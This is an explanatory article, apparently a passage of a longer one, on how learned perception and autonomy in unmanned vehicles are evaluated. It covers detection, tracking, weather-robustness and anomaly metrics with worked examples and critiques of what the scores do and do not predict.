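# Evaluating learning-based perception and autonomy in unmanned vehicles: metrics and what they show about reliability

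## What is tested, and what reliability means for a learned system

An unmanned vehicle travels without a person aboard to steer it. The term covers driverless cars and trucks, drones, small ground robots that deliver parcels or work in fields, surface boats and underwater vehicles. Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues observed in *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (2019) that road vehicles draw more funding and research effort than any other kind. Road vehicles also supply most of the published test results.

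Remote pilots control some unmanned vehicles. Others have to perceive their surroundings and make decisions on board, and developers increasingly use machine learning for this. A training procedure adjusts a model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. Because nobody writes down the rule the model uses to tell a cyclist from a signpost, engineers cannot check that rule directly. They have to infer from tests how the vehicle will behave in places where nobody has tested it.

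### From sensors to control

*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a paper on safety analysis for automated driving, uses as its case study a car approaching a row of parked vehicles while a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. In a scene like this, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the street. Perception turns the raw signals into a description of the objects present, here several stationary vehicles and one pedestrian, each with a position, a size and a velocity. Prediction estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. The planner picks a path and a speed, presumably a lower speed here, and control converts the plan into brake pressure and steering angle. Drones and boats use much the same chain with different sensors and actuators. Under water, sonar performs many of lidar's functions, and thrusters and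 fins replace the wheels.

Nearly every current system uses learned models for perception, many also use them for prediction, and a growing number use them for planning. Most still use conventional feedback control, which engineers can analyze mathematically for stability.

In a modular system, developers build these stages as separate parts, and each passes the next an output that people can read. A tester can therefore check the stages separately, by comparing the object list with what was on the street, comparing the forecast with what the pedestrian did, or giving the planner a perfect object list and evaluating the path it produces. In an end-to-end system, one learned model maps sensor data to a path or a control command. The simplest version turns camera images directly into steering commands. If a car using it steers into the pedestrian's path, a tester cannot tell from the output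 alone whether the network missed the pedestrian or detected one and misjudged the speed.

The contrast is less sharp than it used to be. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that many influential end-to-end designs keep some internal structure, such as a map of occupied space, and train it together with the planner. Much of what a tester can check depends on whether the running vehicle still produces that structure. Some designs produce an object list only during training, to help the network learn about scenes, while others still output it on the road, where a tester can score it. The form of the final output also matters. A tester can check a planned path for collisions, leaving the road and comfort, but a bare steering command has different consequences at different speeds and is hard to judge against a recording.

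Measuring a system at more points makes it easier to find what went wrong, but it does not make the measurements good predictors of how well the vehicle drives. Guan and colleagues note that developers may tune a separate perception module to detection scores that are only weakly related to planning, and that a jointly trained model may rely on the car's own motion and make little use of the camera images.

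### Performance, reliability and safety

Performance is how well a system does on a particular test, such as the share of pedestrians it finds in a set of recordings or the share of routes it completes in a simulator. Reliability is the probability that a system works without a defined failure over a stated distance, time or number of demands, under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or harm to people's health, which is close to the definition in *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of how the car industry verifies machine learning. Unlike a performance figure, which describes past results, a reliability figure is a forecast, and it has no meaning until someone has decided what counts as a failure.

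Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 trips. It arrives on 990 of them, gives up and stands still on nine, and knocks someone over on one. Its success rate is 99% if failure means not delivering the parcel, and 99.9% if failure means hitting a person. An engineer then makes the robot more timid, and over another 1,000 trips it stands still on 50 and hits nobody. Its delivery rate falls from 99% to 95%. Its collision record looks better, but a difference of one collision in 1,000 trips is far too little evidence to be sure that it improved. Jenihhin and colleagues make the general point that a system can be reliable without being safe, and vice versa.

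A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed the difference across a city. The robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally send a request for someone to confirm the choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived together that some answers were delayed. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that cars stopped mid-ride and disrupted traffic. Each stop may have been the cautious choice on its own, since a stationary car is unlikely to run anyone over, but the passengers did not reach their destinations on time. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis blocking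 the way in an earthquake, flood or fire, when stopping would no longer be safe. The 7,000 crossings count only successes, so a reliability figure would also require the number of attempts and a decision on whether a crossing after a long wait is a failure.

Regulators have begun to set legal requirements for both safety and traffic flow. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an automated parking feature must avoid any negative effect on either.

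### The conditions attached to a claim

The "stated conditions" in the definition of reliability are usually an operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and traffic for which the developer designed the vehicle. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) gives the standard wording, which comes from the engineering society SAE and includes time of day and road characteristics as possible restrictions. For drones, boats and other autonomous machines, Jenihhin and colleagues list terrain, weather and modes of communication.

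How an engineer specifies the domain can change what a test result covers. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which applies the idea to farm machines, describes a format with a restrictive mode, which excludes any condition not listed, and a permissive mode, which includes it. A domain that lists rain and fog but not smoke would therefore exclude a drive through wildfire smoke in restrictive mode and allow it in permissive mode.

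Under guidance from the University of York, a developer must then show that the vehicle operates safely within its operating conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimal risk. This detection often depends on the perception system, as when a camera system that must stop operating in thick fog has to recognise the fog first.

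A narrow domain leaves fewer things to test. The Commission's parking rule caps the speed at 30 km/h and requires testers to place the "smallest relevant object" at up to eight kinds of spot on the car's path, such as behind a curve or near the foot of a ramp. This object is the smallest vulnerable road user that the manufacturer specifies the feature can detect. Eight kinds of spot may cover much of what needs testing in a car park, but nobody could draw up a comparable list for a city street.

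### Misses and false alarms

Evaluators score a perception system against ground truth, a reference description of the scene that usually comes from human labellers or from a better sensor than the one under test. A false negative is a real object that the system missed, and a false positive is a reported object that does not exist.

Say that a set of recordings contains 100 pedestrians according to the ground truth. The detector reports 95, of which 90 match real people. It has produced ten false negatives and five false positives, and two ratios follow:

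Precision = correct reports ÷ all reports = 90 ÷ 95 ≈ 94.7%

Recall = correct reports ÷ all real objects = 90 ÷ 100 = 90%

A detector normally attaches a confidence value to each report, and the developer chooses the minimum confidence for a report to count. Lowering this threshold admits more real pedestrians but also more false detections, so recall rises and precision tends to fall. Benchmark scores such as average precision condense that trade-off into one number. The two errors have different consequences on the road, since a missed pedestrian can lead to a collision, while a false detection can make the car brake suddenly with another car close behind. Precision and recall also don't record which pedestrians the detector missed, although missing ten people on a distant pavement matters less than missing one in the car's lane. Labelling mistakes affect both ratios too. If the labellers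 overlooked someone, a correct detection of that person counts as a false positive.

### Why a specification does not settle the matter

Makers of car software have long worked to ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. It follows the V model, in which engineers refine requirements step by step until each component has its own, then test each piece against the requirement written for it. This assumes that the requirements are complete. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, concluded that it may be impossible to write a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian. Rules capture human categories only in part and must be supplemented with examples, which is a large part of the case for using machine learning. Partial rules can still catch some errors. For example, a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, so a system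 can discard any taller "pedestrian" as a false positive, but this rule cannot identify a person in a wheelchair whom the detector missed.

Without a full specification, the training examples have to serve as one, and they are always incomplete. Salay and colleagues add that dangerous situations are often rarer than harmless ones and so may barely appear in the data. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, takes an example from ISO 21448, a companion standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction. In the example, a detector whose code could be entirely correct ignores someone on a skateboard because the skateboard moves faster than the walkers in the training data.

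A tester also cannot try every input. The number of possible 640 by 480 colour images has more than two million digits. Ordinary programs can have vast input spaces too, but their testers can group inputs that the code treats alike, try a few from each group and concentrate on the boundaries. Nobody knows in advance where those boundaries lie for a trained network. Salay and colleagues assessed the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 lists for individual software units and found that some still apply. Testing at boundary values does, because it does not depend on how the component works inside, though somebody still has to know where the boundaries are. A code walk-through needs adapting, and a ban on using one variable name for several purposes does not apply to a neural network.

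Learned systems can also be harder to retest after a change. A programmer who repairs one function can often argue that the rest of the program is unchanged, and repeat only the tests that the repair might affect. Retraining, however, can change all of a model's parameters at once. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) compared two copies of the same image classifier, trained on the same photographs from different random starting points. Both copies classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the images and correct errors on another 5.2%, leaving the average accuracy unchanged.

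Yan and colleagues call the newly broken cases negative flips, and they found them even when the new model was much better. Replacing an early network with a far more accurate one still turned 3% of all images from right to wrong. In another experiment, training the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images the old one got right, cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% at almost the same error rate. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) adds that they are most likely when the new model has to cover additional categories, as a vehicle's detector would if its developer added e-scooters. All of these results concern photographs, so the percentages should not be applied to driving, but the mechanism probably applies there too. Salay and colleagues describe the same instability in powerful learned models generally, and warn that it makes parts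 of an earlier safety assessment hard to reuse. An unchanged score after an update is therefore weak evidence that the vehicle can still handle a scene it handled before.

It is still possible to state what the whole vehicle must do. For the pedestrian between the parked cars, *What's Really Different with AI?* sets the clear goal of preventing collisions with vulnerable road users. It is harder to turn that goal into a number for the detector. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, shifts attention from code to data and tools. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the vehicle's acceptable risk has already been divided into acceptable error rates for its learned parts, which nobody has done for cars that drive themselves while a human stands ready to take over. No standard specifies how many pedestrians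 the detector may miss, at what distance and for how long, before the car as a whole is too dangerous.

### The kinds of evidence

Regulators respond by asking for several kinds of evidence. According to UN News (2026), a draft UN regulation requires automated driving systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must provide evidence from simulation, track tests and real-world trials. The regulation was not yet binding in early October 2026. Under a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months.

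The value of each kind of evidence depends on what a good result lets engineers predict. Scores on labelled recordings show how often perception found what was there, in scenes like the recorded ones. Component tests in the full system show whether a perception error changes what the vehicle does, and whether backups and monitors catch it. Closed-loop tests let the system's actions affect what happens next, whereas open-loop planning tests only score a path on recorded data. Engineers can also search a simulator for situations in which the system fails, but this alone does not show how often such failures occur on the road. Physical trials on courses, in the air and at sea add real sensors and weather, but for a limited number of cases. A count of failure-free miles or missions gives a statistical bound on the failure rate, provided that later conditions resemble the earlier ones. Service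 records give rates of crashes and interventions in actual use, but only for the places and software versions they cover. Investigators reconstruct individual failures in enough detail to find causes that nobody had thought to test for.

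## Perception scored against labelled recordings

Developers can replay the same sensor data through every new version of a perception system and compare the output with the same labels. This makes recordings the cheapest source of evidence, and probably the most widely published. For road vehicles, much of that evidence comes from a few public datasets. In *nuScenes* (2019), Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues introduced 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded with cameras, lidar and radar on roads in Boston and Singapore. They chose the scenes by hand for interesting content, such as jaywalkers, construction sites and rare vehicles, so an error rate on nuScenes does not estimate the error rate on an ordinary drive.

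### From matches to a score

For each object it finds, a 3D detector outputs a box with a position, size and heading, a class such as "car", and a confidence value. Scoring starts by matching these boxes to the labelled ones. One matching rule uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume the detected and labelled boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. On KITTI, an older driving dataset, a car needs an IoU of 0.7 to count as found and a pedestrian needs 0.5, according to *CenterNet3D* (2020), a paper on a lidar detector.

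This rule penalizes the same position error more heavily on small objects. Suppose a detector's only error is to place each box 20 cm too far to one side. For a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, the IoU is 0.8, which counts as a match. For a pedestrian whose box is 60 cm square, it is 0.5, exactly the limit. If the error grows to 60 cm, the pedestrian's two boxes no longer overlap, and the scorer records both a false negative and a false positive, even though a planner might well have slowed the vehicle in response to that detection.

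Caesar and colleagues matched boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground and assessed size and heading separately. This choice affected how the detectors ranked. Under IoU matching, the camera-only detectors had an AP of zero on small objects such as pedestrians and bicycles, which made it impossible to rank them. With a 2 m centre-distance threshold, MonoDIS was clearly the better of the camera-only detectors, and it also scored higher than two lidar detectors on bicycles.

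The scorer then works through the detections from the most confident to the least. Each detection can match only one label, so a second box on the same person counts as a false positive. Take a recording with four pedestrians and five detections:

| Confidence | Matches a pedestrian? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 100% | 25% |
| 0.90 | yes | 100% | 50% |
| 0.70 | no | 67% | 50% |
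| 0.60 | yes | 75% | 75% |
| 0.40 | no | 60% | 75% |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Here precision is 100% over the first half of the recall range and 75% over the next quarter. It counts as zero over the last quarter because the detector misses the fourth pedestrian at every threshold. So AP = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.69. The details of the calculation differ between benchmarks. KITTI averages the precision at 40 recall levels, while nuScenes leaves out the parts of the curve where precision or recall is below 10%. nuScenes repeats the calculation with matching distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, then averages over distances and ten object classes to get mean average precision (mAP).

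Average precision (AP) summarizes a detector's performance across the whole range of confidence thresholds, but a vehicle runs at only one or a few of them. Two detectors with equal AP can therefore perform very differently at the threshold a developer uses.

The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) adds the quality of the matched boxes. It uses five average errors: position in metres, size as one minus the IoU after alignment, heading in radians, velocity in metres per second, and attributes (such as sitting or standing) as the share that the detector got wrong. The formula is:

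NDS = (5 mAP + the sum of (1 − min(1, error)) over the five errors) ÷ 10

For a detector with an mAP of 0.60 and errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, subtracting each error from 1 gives 0.70, 0.75, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, which add up to 3.55. Five times the mAP is 3.00, so the NDS is (3.00 + 3.55) ÷ 10 = 0.655.

Caesar and colleagues reported almost the same mAP for MonoDIS (30.4%) and the lidar detector PointPillars (30.5%), but their NDS values were 38.4% and 45.3%. Much of the gap came from velocity error, which averaged 1.55 m/s for MonoDIS and 0.32 m/s for PointPillars. Because the NDS formula caps each error at 1, MonoDIS would have had the same NDS even if its velocity error had been 10 m/s.

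The nearly equal mAP values also hid large differences between classes. PointPillars had an AP of 59.7% on pedestrians and 1.1% on bicycles, while MonoDIS had 37.0% and 24.5%. For choosing between them for a street with many cyclists, the bicycle AP is more useful than either mAP.

### Tracking, stability and confidence

A tracker links detections from one frame to the next so the vehicle can estimate how each object is moving. The traditional score is multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), which is one minus the ratio of errors (misses, false positives and identity switches) to labelled objects, both counted across all frames. An identity switch happens when the tracker mistakes one object for another. With 1,000 labelled objects, 60 misses, 30 false positives and 10 switches, MOTA is 90%. Misses usually far outnumber switches, so MOTA mostly reflects detection quality.

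Higher order tracking accuracy (HOTA) gives more weight to linking detections across frames. At each matching threshold, it is the square root of the product of detection accuracy and association accuracy, and the final score is the average over thresholds. If a tracker has a detection accuracy of 0.81 but an association accuracy of 0.49 because it often mixes people up, it scores 0.63 at that threshold.

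Good tracking can also conceal bad detection. In *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024), the researchers point out that engineers design trackers to tolerate noise, so a tracking score can look fine while the boxes underneath jitter. They show a stationary car whose shaking box led to a forecast that it was about to merge into traffic. Their Stability Index compares detections of the same object in consecutive frames, after removing the object's real motion:

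Stability = confidence stability × (position stability + size stability + heading stability) ÷ 3

Each term runs from 0 to 1. If confidence stability is 0.9 and the others are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the index is 0.81. A box that is always one metre too far left can still be perfectly stable, so the index is meaningful only alongside an accuracy score.

Wang and colleagues tested eleven detectors on the Waymo Open Dataset. For vehicles, the accuracy and stability scores in their results have a correlation of about 0.83, meaning the more accurate detectors were usually steadier, so their report of no evident correlation seems too strong. One exception was TransFusion, the most accurate detector on vehicles, which had a stability of 82.3 while another with almost the same accuracy reached 84.9. Wang and colleagues also trained one detector to give consistent outputs. In the version with the steadiest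 vehicle boxes, pedestrian stability rose from 68.4 to 73.1 while pedestrian accuracy fell from 69.5 to 67.8, which is better evidence that developers need to measure both accuracy and stability.

Calibration error measures how far a detector's confidence values are from its actual hit rates. If a detector gives 100 boxes a confidence of 0.9, about 90 of them should match real objects. To calculate the error, a tester sorts the detections into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and hit rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If 600 detections have an average confidence of 0.90 and a hit rate of 0.84, and another 400 have an average confidence of 0.60 and a hit rate of 0.65, the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.056.

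A low calibration error is necessary but not sufficient for a monitor that relies on the detector's confidence while the vehicle is driving. Overconfidence at night can cancel underconfidence by day within the same group of predictions. The calculation also omits objects for which the detector reports no box, because they have no confidence value.

### What an average hides

Suppose a detector processes 1,000 frames at 10 frames per second, with one pedestrian in view throughout, and finds the pedestrian in 950 of them. Its recall is 95% however the 50 misses are distributed. They might be scattered, each lasting a tenth of a second, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 1.5 m. A tracker can bridge gaps that short. But if the misses are consecutive, the detector loses the pedestrian for five seconds, during which the car travels 75 m.

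If each frame had an independent 5% chance of a miss, the probability of missing 50 given frames in a row would be about one in 10^65. But the causes of a miss, such as glare, a partly hidden body or an unusual coat, tend to persist from one frame to the next, so multiplying the per-frame miss rates greatly underestimates the chance of a long run of misses.

To separate the two cases, Caesar and colleagues proposed longest gap duration, the longest time for which a tracker loses an object during its track. It would be about 0.1 seconds for the scattered misses and five seconds for the continuous one. In their experiments, MonoDIS had the lowest value on this measure but the most broken tracks, so counting breaks alone would have ranked it last.

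Averages over conditions can also hide poor performance in less common ones. About 11.6% of nuScenes frames were recorded at night. If a detector had 95% recall by day and 50% at night, and objects were spread evenly over the frames, its overall recall would still be about 90%. Averages over objects also count every miss equally, although some newer metrics weight errors by how dangerous they are.

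### Rain, darkness and faulty sensors

Recording enough real fog and snow is slow, so researchers often add artificial corruptions to clear images. A common suite has 15 types, each at five levels of severity, including snow, frost, fog, several kinds of noise and blur, and changes in brightness and contrast. A tester runs the same model on the clean and corrupted copies and reports how far the score falls. Because the scene and its labels stay the same, any drop must come from the corruption.

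Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, checked how closely scores on such tests agree with scores in real bad weather. They studied semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel to a class such as road or person. They scored many existing models, trained on clear city images, on all 15 corruptions at the middle severity and on real photographs of similar streets at night and in rain, snow and fog. The correlation between a model's average synthetic score and its real score was 0.759.

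Agreement varied widely by condition. Synthetic snow correlated with real snow at 0.867, even though the images looked different to a person. Synthetic fog correlated with real fog at only 0.349, and the brightness corruption correlated with real night at 0.270. Synthetic frost correlated more strongly with real fog (0.680) than synthetic fog did.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers do not need to photograph bad conditions, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) draws the same conclusion from the same kind of comparison. That may be reasonable for choosing the more robust of two camera-based models, but it doesn't support a claim about reliability in fog. A correlation describes whether the same models do relatively well in both tests, and it could be perfect even if every model lost twice as much accuracy in real fog as in synthetic fog. For fog and darkness, the synthetic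 tests were also a poor guide to how the models ranked in real conditions.

Editing an image also leaves out much of what weather does to a vehicle. Real rain puts drops on the lens, makes the road reflective and causes vehicles ahead to throw up spray. It weakens lidar returns while blurring the camera image, and it changes how people walk and drive. Night scenes contain headlights and deep shadows that uniformly darkening an image does not create.

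Testers simulate sensor faults in much the same way. They can blank one camera, delete some of the lidar's beams, delay one sensor's data or shift the alignment between two sensors. Developers can repeat these tests exactly, but the tests only cover faults that somebody thought of, usually one at a time. A partly dirty lens or a connector that fails only when the vehicle hits a bump is harder to simulate.

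### Detection distance in controlled rain

A test track lets researchers use real water while controlling the conditions. Jiang, Shi and colleagues used the Virginia Smart Roads, a track with towers that produce rain, for *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025), presented at the CVPR 2026 computer vision conference. A car recorded a red sedan and a dummy pedestrian at distances from about 4 m to 250 m, in clear daylight, rainy daylight, rainy night, and rainy night under streetlights. The SensorRainFall dataset has 1,231 of these front-camera images, with boxes, outlines and measured distances. The paper's supplement gives nominal rain rates of 20 and 40 mm/h, but the main text gives 64 mm/h. The results list only one rainy condition for each kind of light, so they do not show how performance changed with the amount of rain.

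The measure they propose, Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD), is the farthest distance at which a detector is still likely to give a good enough result. For every image they multiply the IoU of the detected object by the detector's confidence. They fit a smooth curve to the average of this score over distance, and split the range wherever the scatter around the curve changes significantly. Assuming a normal distribution, they can then calculate the probability that the score exceeds a chosen quality threshold at each distance:

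PCD = the largest distance at which P(score > quality threshold) > probability threshold

Suppose that for a car 60 m away, detector A has an average score of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and detector B has an average of 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.03. A meets a quality threshold of 0.5 about 84% of the time, and B about 95%. If the developer requires 90%, 60 m is within range for B but not for A, even though A has the higher average. To avoid depending on one pair of thresholds, Jiang and colleagues average PCD over many pairs of thresholds and call the result aPCD.

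The study tested ten models without any further training on the new images. Five were object detectors: Deformable DETR, Grounding DINO, DyHead, YOLOX and GLIP. The other five outlined objects pixel by pixel: Mask R-CNN, ConvNeXt-V2, SOLOv2, Mask2Former and RTMDet. Combining two targets, two tasks and four conditions gave 16 experiments. The table gives aPCD in metres for the object detectors, with the car first and the pedestrian second.

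| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 / 25.3 | 57.2 / 18.7 | 3.8 / 4.6 | 4.8 / 4.1 |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 / 22.4 | 86.6 / 12.6 | 29.6 / 14.1 | 34.3 / 10.2 |
| DyHead | 71.0 / 22.4 | 66.0 / 20.8 | 21.5 / 10.1 | 37.1 / 5.5 |
| YOLOX | 73.1 / 13.5 | 52.4 / 8.0 | 23.8 / 6.0 | 32.2 / 3.0 |
| GLIP | 60.2 / 27.4 | 42.6 / 34.5 | 37.3 / 24.2 | 34.3 / 13.6 |

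Deformable DETR had the longest range for cars on a clear day but by far the shortest on a rainy night. GLIP ranked last on the clear day and first on the rainy night. The five models that outline objects did even worse with pedestrians, and all had an aPCD of zero on the rainy night.

In 11 of the 16 experiments, aPCD and the standard scores agreed about the best model. They disagreed most clearly on detecting cars on a rainy night. DyHead had the higher AP, 0.144 against 0.133 for GLIP (averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95), but GLIP had the better aPCD, 37.3 m against 21.5 m. GLIP's scores fluctuated less, and it failed completely over a shorter stretch beyond 200 m. Jiang and colleagues highlight one other reversal, in outlining pedestrians in clear daylight, but it is much weaker. ConvNeXt-V2 had the better AP, and Mask2Former had the better aPCD by only 23.5 m to 23.4 m.

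*Perception Characteristics Distance* also claims in its abstract that aPCD captures differences in weather and light that traditional metrics do not reflect. The paper's results only partly support this, since AP also reflected the change in conditions. Grounding DINO's AP on cars fell from 0.553 on the clear day to 0.125 on the rainy night. PCD's advantages are that it gives a distance, which an engineer can compare with a braking distance, and that unsteady output lowers it when the developer requires a high probability.

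PCD has its own weakness because it uses raw confidence values. Halving every confidence value a detector produces would shrink its PCD but leave its AP unchanged, since the detections would stay in the same order. Some of the differences in PCD between models may therefore reflect how each one scales its confidence. Wang and colleagues corrected for this in their Stability Index by dividing by the range of confidence values each detector uses.

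The data are also limited. The researchers used one sedan and one dummy, which wore a plastic poncho in every condition, and the poncho produced a halo that made the dummy easier to see. They ran no tests on a dry night, so nobody can separate the effect of darkness from that of rain in the dark. GLIP detected the pedestrian farther away in daytime rain than in clear weather, and all five detectors did worse with the pedestrian under streetlights than without them. These effects could be real or could come from small differences between a few runs. The measured distances are not estimates of any commercial vehicle's detection range.

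### Unfamiliar objects

A standard detector can only assign objects to the classes in its training data. If those classes don't include ladders, the detector may label a ladder that has fallen off a van as a known class or treat it as part of the road. Tests for this problem use scenes containing objects outside the known classes. The system must give each pixel or lidar point an anomaly score, which should be higher on the unfamiliar objects than on the rest of the scene.

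The main camera test sets for anomaly detection, *Fishyscapes*, *SegmentMeIfYouCan* and *RoadAnomaly*, date from 2019 to 2021, and *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still uses them. Some methods train on artificial anomalies. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses objects cut out of ordinary photographs and pasted at random places into street scenes. A model could learn to detect signs of pasting rather than unfamiliar objects, so real objects make a better test. The labels can also be coarse. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street datasets, one collection puts seven main types of anomaly, including animals and unknown vehicles, in a single category. A score on that collection cannot show whether a system finds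 the vehicles but misses the animals.

In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) released a test that uses real objects and both lidar and cameras. They placed objects such as ladders, office chairs, shopping carts and cardboard boxes on or beside the road, and added unusual objects they came across while driving. The 12,661 frames cover clear and cloudy days, night, rain and snow. The models trained only on familiar classes, on routes that did not overlap with the test routes.

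They report three scores. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar point gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so random guessing scores 50%. AP is calculated as it is for detectors. The false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR@95) is the share of familiar points that the system wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar points.

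The best method, LIDO, reached an AUROC of 91.7% and an FPR@95 of 32.7%. Despite the high AUROC, most of its alarms would be false because unfamiliar points are rare, averaging about 300 per test frame. In a scan with 300 unfamiliar points and 100,000 familiar ones, LIDO would catch 285 of the 300 and raise about 32,700 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be right, so braking for every alarm would be impractical.

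The method with the highest AP, 12.6%, had an FPR@95 of 100%. It ranked some unfamiliar points near the top, which raises AP, but ranked others so low that a threshold catching 95% of them would flag practically everything. Another method treated low confidence in the best class as a sign of an unfamiliar object. Its AUROC was 79.4% with one network and 26.4% with another, which is much worse than guessing. The second network usually assigned higher confidence to unfamiliar objects than to familiar ones.

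Catching unfamiliar objects also reduced accuracy on familiar ones. On the test scenes, LIDO's average IoU on known classes was 41.0% when it did not have to flag unfamiliar objects. It fell to 23.0% when the threshold was set to catch most unfamiliar points, because LIDO then relabelled many ordinary points as unknown. Adding cameras did not reliably help. They raised one network's score by 13.5 percentage points on scenes with only familiar objects, but lowered its score on familiar classes in the test scenes by 2.7 points.

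These results come from single frames and one sensor arrangement. A system that observed an object over several seconds might do better. The test also has only two sequences for each condition other than clear weather. Scoring by points or pixels gives large, close objects more weight, so a system can find 95% of the points and still miss a small box entirely. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, adds that judging each pixel separately causes many false positives along the edges of ordinary objects. An FPR@95 of 33% therefore does not mean that a third of the road looks blocked, and a planner could ignore thin outlines more easily than a solid false obstacle in its lane.

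### Labels, repeated scenes and rare objects

Karri, Machado da Silva and Velhote Correia (2023), in *Key Indicators to Assess the Performance of LiDAR-Based Perception Algorithms*, note that a detector's performance depends on the correctness of its labels and the size of its dataset. Label errors also limit what a test can measure. If labellers overlook 20 of 1,000 pedestrians, a perfect detector has a precision of 98%, because the 20 unlabelled pedestrians it detects count as false positives. A difference of one percentage point between two very good detectors may therefore only reflect which of them shares more of the labellers' mistakes.

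According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), nuScenes scoring also excludes any object that returned no lidar or radar signal. This is a reasonable way to keep the comparison fair, since those sensors had nothing to work with, but a vehicle on the road can still hit an object that its lidar cannot detect.

The same paper gives the size of the nuScenes validation set as 6,019 labelled frames with roughly 122,000 objects in range. Those frames come from only 150 scenes, about 40 from each, and many of the objects are the same parked cars counted repeatedly. For a detector with 95% recall, the margin of error would be about half a percentage point either way if each frame contained one independent object. It would be about 3.5 points if all 40 frames in a scene succeeded or failed together, because there would be only 150 independent results. The actual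 margin lies between these two figures. Testers can estimate it by resampling whole scenes instead of single frames, but a leaderboard that lists one number per system doesn't include it.

This problem is worse for rare objects. In nuScenes, the most common class has about 10,000 times as many labels as the least common. If a class has only 20 examples, each miss lowers recall by five percentage points, and if all 20 come from one scene, the test covers little more than a single encounter. Vehicles other than cars need their own recordings, because a drone sees people from above and a boat may have to detect a low buoy among waves.

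Public test sets also become less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a team tries 100 equally good versions of a detector, and chance moves each score independently with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 100 will score about 2.5 points too high on average, and the team will probably publish that one. Keeping the test labels secret and limiting submissions slows this down, but researchers still learn over time which tricks work on a particular set. Caesar and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the KITTI ranking reflected teams' data augmentation more than their algorithms. In their own experiments, PointPillars performed about as well as a simpler camera detector when both had only as much training data as KITTI offers, and clearly better when both had more.

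## Whether perception scores predict what the vehicle does

Average precision penalizes a detector as much for missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane as for missing a car 10 m straight ahead. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to NDS and to tracking scores. False positives raise the same problem, because a detector that always reports a phantom object right in front of the vehicle gets roughly the same mAP as one that always reports it 30 m behind (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020, *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*).

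In response, some researchers score each error by how much it changes the vehicle's plan, and others by how hard the vehicle would have to brake or steer because of it. There has been much less testing of whether these scores predict driving better than AP does.

### Comparing planned paths

A planner-centric metric runs the same planner twice on each scene, once with the ground-truth objects and once with the detector's output, and measures how much the two plans differ. Missing a car in a distant car park usually leaves the plan unchanged, so it barely affects the detector's score.

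Philion and colleagues trained a neural network as the planner, using about 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes. It takes a map and the objects from the past two seconds, and divides the surroundings into squares 30 cm wide. For every quarter of a second over roughly the next four seconds, it estimates the probability that the vehicle will be in each square. Their score is the planning KL divergence (PKL):

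PKL = the sum, over future moments, of D(P, Q)

D(P, Q) = the sum, over all squares, of P × ln(P ÷ Q)

P is the probability of a square when the planner has the ground truth, and Q is its probability when the planner has the detections. PKL is zero for a perfect detector and has no upper limit.

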